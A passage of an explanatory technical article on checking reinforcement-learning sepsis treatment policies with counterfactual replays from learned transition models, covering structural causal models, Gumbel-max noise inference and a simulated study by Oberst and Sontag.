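# Checking a reinforcement-learning policy with counterfactual trajectories from a learned dynamics model

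## Learned models, policies and counterfactual questions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program uses data on past actions and their results to compute a policy, a rule for choosing each action in a sequence. A developer can test a policy for a video game by running it and counting the points, but a hospital cannot test a treatment policy this way because the trials would be on patients. An analyst can instead use records of earlier patients to fit a model of how patients respond to treatment. With this model, the analyst can simulate new patients treated under the policy, or start from a real patient in the records and estimate what would have happened to that person if the policy had chosen the drugs. An alternative history of a recorded case is called a counterfactual trajectory. A doctor can compare it with the patient's chart and judge whether it is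 believable.

### From records to a policy

Sepsis is a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) examines its treatment using the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III, a large research database of hospital stays. A patient's *state* is a summary of the measurements at one moment, such as vital signs and laboratory results. Every four hours the doctors choose an *action*, which combines a dose of intravenous fluid with a dose of vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure). Each dose has five levels, so there are 25 possible actions. The *reward* is a number that scores the result. Here it is zero until the end, when it is positive if the patient survived and negative if not. An *episode* is one patient's full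 sequence of states, actions and rewards. A *policy* assigns an action to each state, or a probability to each action in that state. The doctors' practice, which produced the records, is the recorded policy (papers call it the behaviour policy). The policy under test is the computed one.

A *Markov decision process* consists of the states, the actions, the rewards, a distribution for the first state, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) of each next state s′ for a state s and an action a. "Markov" means that, given the present state and action, what happens next is assumed not to depend on the earlier history. This is a strong assumption for patients. Gottesman and colleagues ask, for instance, whether the last dose of a vasopressor is enough to predict the response to the next one, or whether the state must also include the cumulative dose.

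The simplest way to get the probabilities is to count. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024), in *ICU-Sepsis*, sort the measurements of about 17,000 MIMIC-III patients into clusters, treat each cluster as a state (716 in the end, with a few added for how episodes finish), and compute

P(s′ | s, a) = C(s, a, s′) / C(s, a),

where C(s, a) is the number of times doctors took action a in state s, and C(s, a, s′) is the number of those times that the patient was in s′ four hours later. If doctors chose a certain dose 50 times in some state, and 10 of those patients moved to a particular worse state, the probability is 0.2. The complete table is the transition model, or learned dynamics model. Many of its cells would rest on a handful of patients, so Choudhary and colleagues rule out any action that occurs fewer than 20 times in a state.

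Computing a policy from the table is then mostly bookkeeping. Score survival as 1 and everything else as 0, and let V(s) be the best achievable chance of survival from state s. V must satisfy

V(s) = the maximum over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over next states, with V equal to 1 at survival and 0 at death. An algorithm called value iteration starts from a guess, applies the right-hand side to every state, and repeats until the numbers stop moving. The policy is the action that attains the maximum in each state. In the ICU-Sepsis model, treatment at random gives a survival rate of 0.78 and the computed policy gives 0.88.

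These survival rates apply only within the table, and Choudhary and colleagues warn against drawing medical conclusions from them. A policy that chooses the action with the highest estimated value inherits the table's errors and favours actions whose benefit the table overstates. Gottesman and colleagues saw learned policies recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died, so the data contained no evidence against minimal treatment.

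### One average for a whole policy

The usual check is *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates a policy's average reward from data that another policy produced. Importance weighting does this by reweighting the recorded episodes. At each step, the probability of the recorded action under the policy being tested is divided by its probability under the policy that produced the data. The product of these ratios is the episode's weight, and the estimate is the average across episodes of weight times total reward. If the policy being tested always picks a single action in each state, one disagreement with the doctors' recorded actions makes the episode's weight zero.

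Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, show that the number of episodes this method needs for a given accuracy can grow exponentially with episode length. If the doctors had chosen between two actions by coin toss, for example, only about one 20-step episode in a million would match a fixed policy at every step. In the sepsis records, Gottesman and colleagues found that on average only 25 of 3,855 test patients had nonzero weight under the learned policy. These patients had stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for patients overall. One of their estimators ranked a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above all the others. The patients who had received neither were less sick. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) similarly reports that a zero-drug policy seemed to outperform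 the doctors.

Simulation does not need matching patients. The analyst draws a first state, looks up the tested policy's action for that state, draws the next state from the transition model, and repeats until the episode ends. An episode simulated this way, with newly drawn chance events, is a fresh rollout, and the average reward over many of them estimates the policy's value. These estimates vary much less than importance-weighted ones, but in Gottesman and colleagues' data they were far too high. On the scale used there, the doctors' policy was worth about 30, and a hospital with no deaths would score about 50. The model's estimate for the learned policy was about 70, which would require both zero deaths and much shorter stays.

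Medical studies now tend to evaluate a policy with several estimators. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) reports four, including importance weighting and rollouts in a learned transition model. Using several gives some protection against the flaws of any one, but each still returns an average. A policy that would save 30 patients in a thousand and kill 20 others who would survive under current care has the same average survival as a policy that saves 10 and harms nobody. A wrong average also doesn't show which state or drug caused the error.

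Several estimators can misjudge a policy's value at once. In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) built a small sepsis simulator so that they could measure a policy's true performance. They recorded 1,000 episodes under a deliberately good policy, removed the patients' glucose level and diabetes status from the records, and fitted a transition model and a new policy to the remaining data. Importance weighting and new rollouts from the fitted model both rated the new policy above the recorded one, but it did worse when run in the simulator.

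### Replaying one patient

Looking at individual cases is the obvious remedy, but a transition model gives only probabilities. To replay an episode, an analyst needs a rule for how chance and treatment together produced what happened. A *structural causal model* (SCM) supplies one. In an SCM every variable is a deterministic function of its direct causes and of a noise variable, and the noise variables are independent of one another. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, write the next state as

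S(t+1) = f(S(t), A(t), U(t)),

where U(t) stands for every source of chance at step t, such as some trait of the patient that nobody measured. Once U(t) has a value, state and action settle the next state completely. The probabilities come back when U(t) varies, and f has to reproduce those of the transition model. Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, show that an analyst can always rewrite a decision process in this form, even one in which the state is only partly visible.

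With an SCM in hand, a counterfactual takes three steps:

1. Infer the noise. For each step of the recorded episode, work out which values of U(t) could have led from the recorded state and action to the recorded next state, and how probable each value is.
2. Change the actions. Put the policy under test in the doctors' place and leave the rest of the model alone.
3. Recompute. Start from the recorded first state and run the functions forward with the inferred noise.

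A fresh rollout uses the same functions and policy. It differs only in the noise, which the analyst draws anew without using any recorded outcome.

Inferring the noise requires a sampling method, commonly Gumbel-max sampling, when there are hundreds of possible next states, but with two outcomes it can be calculated by hand. In an invented example with a single decision, the noise U is uniform between 0 and 1, and a patient improves under treatment A if U is below 0.5 and under treatment B if U is below 0.7. If a patient receives A and does not improve, U must lie between 0.5 and 1, with every value in that range equally likely. With the same noise, this patient would have improved under B if U is between 0.5 and 0.7, so the counterfactual probability of improvement is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. A fresh rollout under B draws U from the full range and gives a probability of 0.7. For a patient who did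 improve under A, the counterfactual probability under B is 1, and averaging over both groups gives 0.7 again.

The figures 0.4 and 0.7 are therefore compatible. The 0.7 describes what would happen to such patients if they received B, while the 0.4 describes what would have happened to this patient, whose failure to improve under A is evidence of being hard to treat. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, places the first question at the intervention level of a hierarchy and the second at the counterfactual level, and Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, keep the division. Experiments can settle the first kind of question but not the second because, as Pearl points out, nobody can re-run a trial on people who took the drug to see how they would have fared without it. How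 much the distinction matters in practice is largely an open question, according to *Causality in the human niche* (2025).

The single-patient answer depends on an assumption that cannot be checked against the data. Suppose B worked whenever U was *above* 0.3. It would still help 70 per cent of patients, and no trial could distinguish this rule from the original one. Yet every patient who failed to improve under A would have improved under B, so the counterfactual probability would be 1 instead of 0.4. Bodik (2026), in *Retrospective Counterfactual Prediction by Conditioning on the Factual Outcome*, proves that two worlds can produce identical data and still differ in what would have happened to an individual. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) describes the choice between such worlds as arbitrary and unfalsifiable. That may be a little strong, because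 background knowledge can make some rules more credible than others. Bodik argues that a patient's outcomes under two treatments are usually positively correlated, since the same hidden traits affect both, and reports such correlations in more than 30 real datasets. Of the two rules for B, only the original fits this pattern.

Many papers use "counterfactual" for both kinds of question. Oberst and Sontag remarked on this in 2019, and Bodik finds that most methods for "counterfactual prediction" use a person's characteristics but ignore the person's actual outcome. *Semiparametric Inference for Counterfactual Regression under Intervention-Driven Shift* (2025), for example, applies the term to predictions for a population in which the chances of receiving treatment have shifted. Readers can tell the two apart by checking whether the computation uses the recorded outcome. If it doesn't, the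 answer is about similar patients in general, even if the paper's title includes the word "counterfactual".

### How the fitted model can be wrong

Fresh rollouts and counterfactual trajectories both rely on the transition model. *Misspecification* is any mismatch between that model and the real process, and it can arise at several points.

The learned model may lack a variable that affects the outcome. In Oberst and Sontag's simulator, a patient goes home only when all four vital signs are normal and all treatment has stopped. The fitted model omitted one of these signs, glucose. Only a fifth of the patients had diabetes, and glucose problems were fairly rare, so most patients whose other three signs were normal went home once treatment stopped. The model therefore assigned a high probability to discharge after treatment stopped, even for a patient with dangerously low glucose. Gottesman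 and colleagues stress that statistics alone cannot show that the records contain every such variable, so someone who knows the disease has to make that case.

A learned model's probabilities can be wrong even when it includes every relevant variable. Suppose a treatment saves 80 per cent of patients in some state, but the records contain only five patients who received it. There is about a one in three chance that all five survive, in which case the model estimates the survival probability as 1. With 20 patients, the chance that all survive falls to about one in a hundred, which helps explain why Choudhary and colleagues raised the minimum count from the 5 used in earlier work to 20. Oberst and Sontag deliberately introduced wrong values by assigning certain death to every combination of state and action absent from their records, to keep the learned policy away from untried treatments.

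The outcome may also be miscoded. Choudhary and colleagues define survival as being alive after 90 days. If an analyst instead counted everyone who left intensive care alive as a survivor, a patient who died on an ordinary ward a week later would count as a success, and a policy that moved patients out too early would look excellent. More records would not help, because they would be coded the same way.

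Choosing the wrong function f is a separate problem. Lally and colleagues distinguish statistical uncertainty about the probabilities, which shrinks as records accumulate, from causal uncertainty about the SCM behind them, which would remain even if every probability were known exactly. If treatment B followed the reversed rule, an analyst who assumed the original one would get correct fresh rollouts but would be wrong about how the patient who failed to improve under A would have done under B.

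## How a counterfactual trajectory is sampled

The transition model limits which functions f an SCM can use but does not determine a single one, as the two rules for treatment B showed. When a step has more than two possible results, functions that fit the model can produce completely different counterfactual outcomes for the same patient.

### Why transition probabilities do not fix the answer

Oberst and Sontag illustrate this with a single step and four possible outcomes. Under the recorded action, outcomes 1 to 4 have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2. Under an alternative action, they have probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The recorded outcome is 2, and the problem is to infer which outcome the alternative action would have led to.

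One way to build f is to divide the line from 0 to 1 into intervals, one for each outcome, each as long as that outcome's probability. The program draws U uniformly between 0 and 1 and returns the outcome whose interval contains it. If the outcomes are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, then outcome 2 occupies the interval from 0.25 to 0.5 under the recorded action, so U must be in that range. Under the alternative action, outcome 1 has probability 0, outcome 2 occupies 0 to 0.25, and outcome 3 occupies 0.25 to 0.5, so the counterfactual outcome is certain to be 3.

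Now suppose the order is 1, 2, 4, 3. Given the record, U still lies between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the alternative action, outcome 4 covers everything from 0.25 to 0.75, so the counterfactual outcome is certain to be 4. If the order begins with outcome 2 instead, outcome 2 covers 0 to 0.25 under both actions, so changing the action makes no difference to this patient. All these orders reproduce both sets of probabilities exactly.

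The transition model has a separate list of outcome probabilities for each state and action. Nothing in the model links these lists, so it does not give the chance that the noise behind outcome 2 under one action would produce outcome 4 under another. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues, 2021) treats the missing link as a *coupling*, a joint distribution over the two outcomes that agrees with both lists. In the example, a coupling is a four-by-four grid of probabilities whose rows add up to 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 and whose columns add up to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Many grids meet these conditions. In each, the counterfactual distribution is the row for outcome 2 divided by its total, 0.25.

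The freedom grows quickly with the number of states and actions. Lally and colleagues treat each value of the noise as a lookup table that gives a next state for every state-action pair. With three states and two actions, there are 3⁶ = 729 such tables, and an SCM assigns a probability to each. The transition model provides only 12 independent numbers to constrain those probabilities.

In *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, Haugh and Singal (2022) give each state-action pair its own noise variable and ask how these variables depend on one another. A fresh draw corresponds to the independent coupling, under which the recorded outcome gives no information about what another action would have done, and the counterfactual probabilities are 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. If a single number determines all the noise variables, as in the line construction, the recorded outcome can completely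 determine the counterfactual one.

### Counterfactual stability

Oberst and Sontag find outcome 3 unintuitive as an answer. The alternative action lowers the probability of outcome 3 from 0.3 to 0.25 and leaves that of outcome 2 unchanged, so it is hard to see why the patient would have moved from 2 to 3. They propose an assumption that forbids such moves. Let p_j be the probability of outcome j under the recorded action and p′_j its probability under the alternative. An SCM satisfies *counterfactual stability* if, when the record shows outcome i, the following holds for every other outcome j:

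if p′_i / p_i ≥ p′_j / p_j, then the counterfactual outcome cannot be j.

The outcome can therefore change only to one whose probability rose relative to that of the recorded outcome. In the example, the ratios p′_j / p_j for outcomes 1 to 4 are 0, 1, 0.83 and 2.5. The recorded outcome, 2, has a ratio of 1, so stability excludes outcomes 1 and 3 and permits 2 and 4. This rules out the order 1, 2, 3, 4, but not the orders 1, 2, 4, 3 and 2, 1, 3, 4. Stability alone still allows any probability between 0 and 1 for outcome 4.

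With only two outcomes, the stability assumption is enough. It then implies *monotonicity*, an older assumption from epidemiology that a treatment which raises the overall chance of success never turns an individual success into a failure. If the probability of success rises from p to p′, the probability of failure falls from 1 − p to 1 − p′. The ratio of new to old probability is therefore larger for success than for failure, so under the stability assumption a success cannot become a failure.

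In the earlier example, treatment B has the higher overall chance of success, so everyone who improved under A must also improve under B. The original rule for B meets this condition, while the reversed rule does not, because a patient with U below 0.3 would improve under A but not under B. The probability that the patient who did not improve under A would have improved under B is 0.4 in every SCM that meets the condition.

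Whether stability is believable depends on the application. Haugh and Singal consider three ordered results, bad, better and best, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 without treatment and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 with it. Suppose we know from medicine that the treatment never makes anyone worse, and an untreated patient had the "better" result. Treatment lowers the probability of "better" by a third and leaves that of "bad" unchanged, so "bad" becomes more likely relative to "better". Stability therefore permits "bad" as the counterfactual result, even though we know the treatment can't make the patient worse. The definition of stability ignores the order of the outcomes, so an analyst who knows the order has to add that knowledge separately.

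### The Gumbel-max model

Since stability leaves a range of answers, Oberst and Sontag choose one SCM that satisfies it. Their Gumbel-max model gives every possible next state a score and picks the state with the highest:

S(t+1) = the j that maximises log P(j | S(t), A(t)) + G_j(t).

The noise U(t) is now a list of numbers G_j(t), one for each possible next state. They are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a longer tail on the right. A program can generate each draw by taking u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computing −log(−log u). With this noise, state j gets the highest score with probability exactly P(j | S(t), A(t)), so an analyst can put any transition model with discrete states into this form without refitting it.

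The model satisfies stability because changing the action leaves the noise unchanged and shifts the score of each outcome j by log(p′_j / p_j). In the four-outcome example, outcome 1 drops out, outcome 2 keeps its score, outcome 3 loses 0.18 and outcome 4 gains 0.92. Outcome 3 already scored lower than outcome 2, and the gap is now wider. Outcome 4 overtakes outcome 2 if its score was less than 0.92 lower.

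To find how often that happens, start with the probability that outcome 2 has the highest score under both actions. Under the recorded action it does so if, for every other outcome j,

G_2 > G_j + log(p_j / p_2).

Under the alternative action, the condition is the same, with p′_j / p′_2 replacing p_j / p_2. Both conditions hold when G_2 exceeds G_j plus the logarithm of the larger ratio.

| Outcome j | p_j / p_2 | p′_j / p′_2 | Larger ratio |
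|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2 | 2 |

The combined condition has the form of another Gumbel-max choice, in which outcome 2 has weight 1 and the others have weights 1, 1.2 and 2. The chance that an outcome comes out on top is its weight divided by the total, which for outcome 2 is

1 / (1 + 1 + 1.2 + 2) = 1/5.2 ≈ 0.192.

Outcome 2 occurs under both actions with probability 0.192. The record already shows outcome 2 under the recorded action, where it had probability 0.25, so the conditional probability of outcome 2 under the alternative action is 0.192 / 0.25 ≈ 0.77. Stability excludes outcomes 1 and 3, so the remaining 0.23 goes to outcome 4. Lorberbom and colleagues prove the general formula this way. A fresh draw under the alternative action would give outcome 2 with a probability of only 0.25.

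The figure of 0.77 depends on the choice of the Gumbel-max model. Oberst and Sontag did not know whether any other SCM satisfied stability for more than two outcomes and could reproduce every set of probabilities. Haugh and Singal showed that others do. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) proves that the Gumbel-max model is unique under a stronger assumption, which is that each option has a fixed score plus its own independent noise from a common distribution, and the option with the highest total is chosen. Economists have long used this assumption to model shoppers choosing between brands, where it is reasonable, but it is less obvious that a patient's physiology works this way.

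The Gumbel-max model also keeps the recorded outcome less often than it could. In the example, an SCM with the order 2, 1, 3, 4 keeps outcome 2 with certainty, while the Gumbel-max model keeps it 77 per cent of the time. Lorberbom and colleagues prove that the model's overall chance of keeping the outcome is always at least half the maximum, and that no SCM can reach the maximum for every pair of distributions over three outcomes. For example, three actions could each split the probability equally between two outcomes, the first between 1 and 2, the second between 1 and 3, and the third between 2 and 3. To keep outcome 1 as often as possible, the same half of the noise values must produce it under the first two actions. The other half must then produce outcome 2 under the first action and outcome 3 under the second. To reach the maximum with both of these actions, the third would have to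 produce outcomes 2 and 3 from the same noise values, which is impossible because each noise value gives only one outcome per action.

The Gumbel-max model also gives some odd results. In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025) describe a recorded step that led to state 1, where states 0, 1 and 2 had probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. From a different starting state, the probabilities are 0.4, 0 and 0.6. The model raises the counterfactual probability of state 2 from 0.6 to 0.65, even though state 2 was possible in the recorded step and did not occur. It does so because states 0 and 2 both had to score below state 1, which leaves their scores closer together than fresh draws would be, so state 2's higher probability determines the outcome more often. In Haugh and Singal's example, the model gives the untreated patient a 6 per cent chance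 of doing badly under a treatment assumed to harm nobody.

These distortions are modest and may be acceptable when the purpose is to pick out episodes for a doctor to read. They matter more if someone wants to quote the probability itself. Lorberbom and colleagues respond by training the mechanism for a stated purpose, such as estimating a treatment's effect with as little variance as possible. Lally and colleagues instead calculate bounds over all SCMs that fit the transition model and a few added assumptions.

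### Inferring the noise

The 0.77 came from a formula, but a replay requires actual noise values that can be reused with other states and actions. Oberst and Sontag describe two ways to sample them.

The simplest method is rejection sampling. The program draws a full set of Gumbel values, computes the scores under the recorded action, and keeps the set only if the recorded outcome has the highest score. In the example, it keeps one set in four on average. If the record contains a transition with probability 0.01, the program discards about 99 of every 100 sets.

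The alternative wastes nothing. It relies on the fact that the highest score is statistically independent of which outcome has it, and itself follows a standard Gumbel distribution. The program can therefore draw the maximum first, assign it to the recorded outcome, and fill in the rest below it:

1. Draw the maximum m from a standard Gumbel distribution and make it the score of the recorded outcome.
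2. For every other outcome j, draw a score from a Gumbel distribution shifted by log p_j and truncated at m, so that no value above m can occur. With v drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the score is −log(e^(−m) − log(v) / p_j).
3. Subtract log p_j from each score to recover the noise G_j.

Suppose m is 0.37 in the four-outcome example. If v is 0.5 for outcome 4, its score is −1.43. The alternative action adds 0.92, raising the score to −0.51, and outcome 2 still has the highest score. If v is 0.9, outcome 4 starts at −0.20, rises to 0.72 and becomes the counterfactual outcome. Over many draws, outcome 4 has the highest score 23 per cent of the time.

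An outcome that is impossible under the recorded action has a log-probability of minus infinity, so it could not have had the highest score whatever its noise was. The record therefore contains no information about that noise, and the program draws it from the ordinary Gumbel distribution. If the recorded action and the alternative have no possible outcome in common, this applies to every outcome the alternative could produce, and the counterfactual step is equivalent to a new sample from the model under the alternative action.

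### Replaying a whole episode

A recorded episode consists of states s_0, s_1, …, s_T and the actions a_0, …, a_(T−1) taken between them. The noise at different steps is independent, and the record includes every state the model uses, so the program can infer the noise for each step separately from s_t, a_t and s_(t+1). The full procedure is:

1. For every step t, draw a list of noise values G(t) that is consistent with the recorded move from s_t to s_(t+1) under a_t.
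2. Set the first state of the replay, s̃_0, to the recorded first state s_0.
3. Look up the action that the policy under test takes in the current replay state, ã_t = π(s̃_t).
4. For every possible next state j, add G_j(t) to log P(j | s̃_t, ã_t). The state with the highest total is s̃_(t+1).
5. Move on to the next step and repeat from step 3 until the episode ends.
6. Return to step 1 with new draws of the noise to get another replay of the same episode.

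Working one step at a time also keeps rejection sampling feasible. If every transition in a 20-step episode had probability 0.25, the program would need about 80 attempts in total. If it instead drew noise for the whole episode and rejected it unless all 20 transitions matched, it would need about a trillion attempts.

In a talk on their method, Oberst and Sontag use an example to explain why the noise is reused. A patient with an infection receives antibiotics and has a drug reaction, and the doctors respond with mechanical ventilation and later sedation. The new policy would also have started with antibiotics. In a fresh rollout the infection might simply clear, and the policy would look better than the doctors only because of luck. In the replay the drug reaction happens again, so any difference in the result comes from the policy's later choices.

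The drug reaction is certain to recur. The replay starts in the recorded state, and if the policy chooses the recorded action at step 0, all the log-probabilities are the same as when the program inferred the noise. The program accepted only noise that gives s_1 the highest score, so the replay moves to s_1. By the same argument, the replay follows the record until the policy first chooses a different action. In the simulated sepsis study, Oberst and Sontag show five replays of one patient that coincide with the record until the actions diverge at step 2. This agreement is not evidence of the transition model's quality, because even a badly wrong table would reproduce the record if it gave every recorded transition a nonzero probability.

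A policy that picks its actions partly at random has its own noise. Buesing and colleagues show that an analyst can infer some noise variables from the record and draw others afresh without biasing the average over many episodes, as long as the model is correct. The program can therefore keep the noise inferred for the patient and redraw the policy's noise. The replay then follows the record only while the drawn actions match the doctors'.

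After the split, the replay may be in a state that the patient never visited. The program still uses the noise from the same step of the record, although it inferred that noise from a different state. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, define the counterfactual probabilities this way for every state at every step. "The same luck" is a looser idea here, because noise in the Gumbel-max model belongs to particular next states. A draw might favour, say, cluster 212 of the patient measurements, which has a clear effect when the replay is in a state from which cluster 212 is likely. If the replay is in a state far from cluster 212, that cluster may be impossible to reach, and the recorded outcome then has little or no effect. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) examines this loss of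 influence.

The replay can also run longer than the record. If a patient died at step 6 but is still alive at that point in the replay, there are no later observations from which to infer the noise. The program has to sample new noise, so the rest of the replay is an ordinary rollout.

Everything so far assumes that the record contains the states. Haugh and Singal study a case in which it does not. A woman dies of breast cancer after her insurer refused to pay for scans, and a court asks whether regular scans would have saved her. Nobody knew the stage of her disease during the months without scans, so the analyst must first infer the possible histories of the stage from the test results and the date of death, and then infer the noise behind each history. If she died soon after the scans stopped, the cancer was probably aggressive, and scans would have been less likely to save her.

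### Continuous measurements

When the state is a number such as blood pressure, a common kind of model makes the inference trivial. It predicts a mean μ(s, a) and a spread σ(s, a), and the next state is

S(t+1) = μ(S(t), A(t)) + σ(S(t), A(t)) · U(t),

with U(t) drawn from a fixed distribution, usually a standard bell curve. The recorded next state then determines the noise exactly. It is the prediction residual, the recorded value minus the predicted mean, divided by the spread. Buesing and colleagues relate their construction to this way of writing a model, which machine-learning researchers call reparameterisation. They point out that Stochastic Value Gradient, an earlier algorithm for improving policies, can count as a counterfactual method for this reason.

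Suppose a model predicts a blood pressure of 70 after the recorded dose, with a spread of 4, and the patient's actual pressure was 62. The noise is (62 − 70) / 4 = −2. For a larger dose the model predicts 78 with the same spread, so the counterfactual pressure is 78 − 2 × 4 = 70. The patient does worse than predicted under both doses. Unlike a Gumbel value, which is attached to one cluster, this noise has the same meaning in any state. It is also calculated rather than sampled, so with a deterministic policy each recorded episode has exactly one replay.

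The single answer can give a false impression of certainty, because it still depends on an assumption about f. Suppose the noise is added under the recorded dose and subtracted under the larger one. The noise follows a symmetric bell curve, so the model's predictions for each dose stay the same, but the counterfactual pressure becomes 78 + 8 = 86. As with the two rules for treatment B, only medical knowledge can favour one version over the other. The residual also includes the model's own errors. If the patient's pressure was 8 below the prediction because the model overestimates the drug's effect in people like her, the replay counts this error as noise and carries it into the counterfactual.

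### What it costs to run

At each step, a Gumbel-max replay needs a random number for every possible next state, while a fresh rollout needs only one. With the 716 patient states of the ICU-Sepsis model, five replays of a 20-step episode take about 72,000 draws. Doing this for a thousand patients takes about 72 million draws, which an ordinary computer can generate in seconds. Five replays give only a rough estimate of a probability, as Oberst and Sontag acknowledge. If the true probability is 0.77, the standard error is 0.19 with five replays, 0.04 with a hundred and 0.01 with a thousand.

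Finding the counterfactual probabilities for every state and action takes far more computation than sampling a few histories. Tsirtsis and colleagues need these probabilities to search for the small set of changed actions that would have improved an outcome most. They estimate each one by drawing many sets of noise and counting how often a given next state has the highest score. With 716 states and 25 actions, one set of noise at one step requires almost 13 million scores. A thousand sets over 20 steps require about 256 billion scores for one patient. Lally and colleagues avoid the sampling by using exact formulas for their bounds, and report that their method ran between 4 and 251 times faster than the Gumbel-max model in their tests.

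## The case for counterfactual trajectories

Replaying an episode takes more computation than simulating a new one, and it requires a choice of f that no data can test. Oberst and Sontag think it is worthwhile because each replay is based on a real patient's episode. If a replay shows a particular woman who died in intensive care going home on the second day under the new policy, a doctor can open her chart and judge whether that was possible. The doctor can do little with a claim that the policy would raise the average reward from 0.3 to 0.8.

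### From an average to a patient

Doctors could review a policy without any simulation by reading old charts alongside its recommendations. Oberst and Sontag argue that this is slow and that disagreements are hard to interpret. Doctors would learn nothing from a policy that always agreed with them, so an unusual recommendation may be a mistake or a discovery. They propose also showing doctors what the fitted model predicts would have happened under the recommended treatment. The policy prefers that treatment because of its predicted consequences, so seeing them helps a doctor understand the recommendation. If the policy stops a drug because the model predicts immediate discharge, the doctor can ask whether this patient was fit to leave.

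Courts already reason about individual cases in a similar way. In a malpractice suit, the plaintiff has to show that the injury would not have happened without the doctor's error.

Oberst (2019), in *Counterfactual policy introspection using structural causal models*, his master's thesis, describes replays as a way to break a model's estimate of reward into specific claims about specific episodes. Let R(τ) be the total reward in a recorded episode τ, and R(τ̃) the total reward in a replay of it. If the SCM is correct, the policy's average gain over the recorded policy is

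gain = the average over recorded episodes τ of [ E(R(τ̃) | τ) − R(τ) ],

where E(R(τ̃) | τ) is the average over many replays of the same episode. Suppose a model predicts that a policy would raise survival among 1,000 patients from 80 to 90 per cent. The replays then have to produce a net 100 extra survivors, and an analyst can list the patients concerned.

Without replays, an analyst can learn something about where the gain comes from by averaging fresh rollouts separately for each first state. The averages might show that most of the gain comes from patients who arrive with low blood pressure. But only a replay can distinguish between two patients who arrived in the same state, one of whom recovered while the other had a drug reaction, because it uses what happened after arrival.

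The strongest part of the argument is that doctors can check counterfactual trajectories against information the fitted model never used, such as the notes, scans and diagnoses in a patient's chart. Most statistical checks can't use this information. If the analyst left glucose out of the state, held-out episodes coded in the same way also lack glucose, so testing the model on them won't reveal the omission. A doctor with the full chart may notice it at once. In their talk, Oberst and Sontag offer the rule of thumb that the model or the policy may be flawed if a counterfactual trajectory is unreasonable given everything known about the patient.

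A doctor could also compare the patient's chart with a new rollout that starts from the same first state. Oberst and Sontag call this unfair, because the simulated patient may have better luck. A doctor who saw an implausible recovery would have to work out whether the policy or the new chance events had caused it.

### The simulated sepsis study

Oberst and Sontag tested the method in their sepsis simulator, where they could check its results against the truth. The simulator tracks heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose, each at a few levels such as low, normal and high. Diabetes makes glucose fluctuate more. At every step, a policy chooses whether to give each of three treatments (antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation), so there are eight possible actions. A patient dies when at least three vital signs are abnormal at the same time, which scores −1. Discharge requires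 four normal signs and no treatment, and scores +1. If neither has happened after 20 steps, the score is 0.

They computed the recorded policy with full knowledge of the simulator, including who had diabetes, so that it would be hard to beat. For variety, they had it choose a random alternative action 5 per cent of the time. They then deleted glucose and diabetes from the 1,000 recorded episodes, which merged the simulator's 1,440 states into 144, each combining ten of the original states. They fitted the model by counting transitions between the merged states, and tested the policy that was best according to that model. They expected this policy to perform badly because it came from limited records with two variables missing.

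The policy under test scored higher than the recorded policy under importance weighting, fresh rollouts and replays (five per recorded episode), but it did worse in 1,000 new episodes run in the simulator. The replay estimates were about as optimistic as those from fresh rollouts, so an analyst who used replays only to calculate an average would have been misled just as badly.

The main experiment used a single set of 1,000 episodes. In an appendix, Oberst and Sontag repeated the process 100 times without the replays, then did the same with nothing hidden from the fitted model. The table gives the mean reward and, in brackets, the range that covers 95 per cent of the repeats.

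| | Glucose and diabetes hidden | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded policy | 0.31 (0.27 to 0.35) | 0.31 (0.27 to 0.35) |
| Policy under test, importance weighting on the training episodes | 0.61 (−0.42 to 0.99) | 0.58 (−0.23 to 0.92) |
| Policy under test, importance weighting on 1,000 separate episodes | 0.32 (−0.92 to 0.99) | −0.04 (−0.94 to 0.80) |
| Policy under test, fresh rollouts from the fitted model | 0.81 (0.57 to 0.96) | 0.58 (0.37 to 0.73) |
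| Policy under test, run in the simulator | −0.27 (−0.59 to 0.05) | −0.19 (−0.41 to 0.00) |

With the two variables hidden, the fitted model overestimated the policy's reward by more than 1 on a scale from −1 to 1. Importance weighting on separate episodes gave estimates that spanned almost the whole scale, so a single estimate would be of little use.

### Choosing which charts to read

Doctors are unlikely to read 1,000 charts, so the next step is to select the episodes most worth reviewing. Oberst and Sontag sort the episodes into a three-by-three table. The rows give the recorded outcome (death, discharge, or neither within 20 steps), and the columns give the most common outcome among the patient's five replays. Patients on the diagonal have the same outcome under both policies, according to the model. For patients in the other cells, the model predicts that the policy would have changed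 the outcome.

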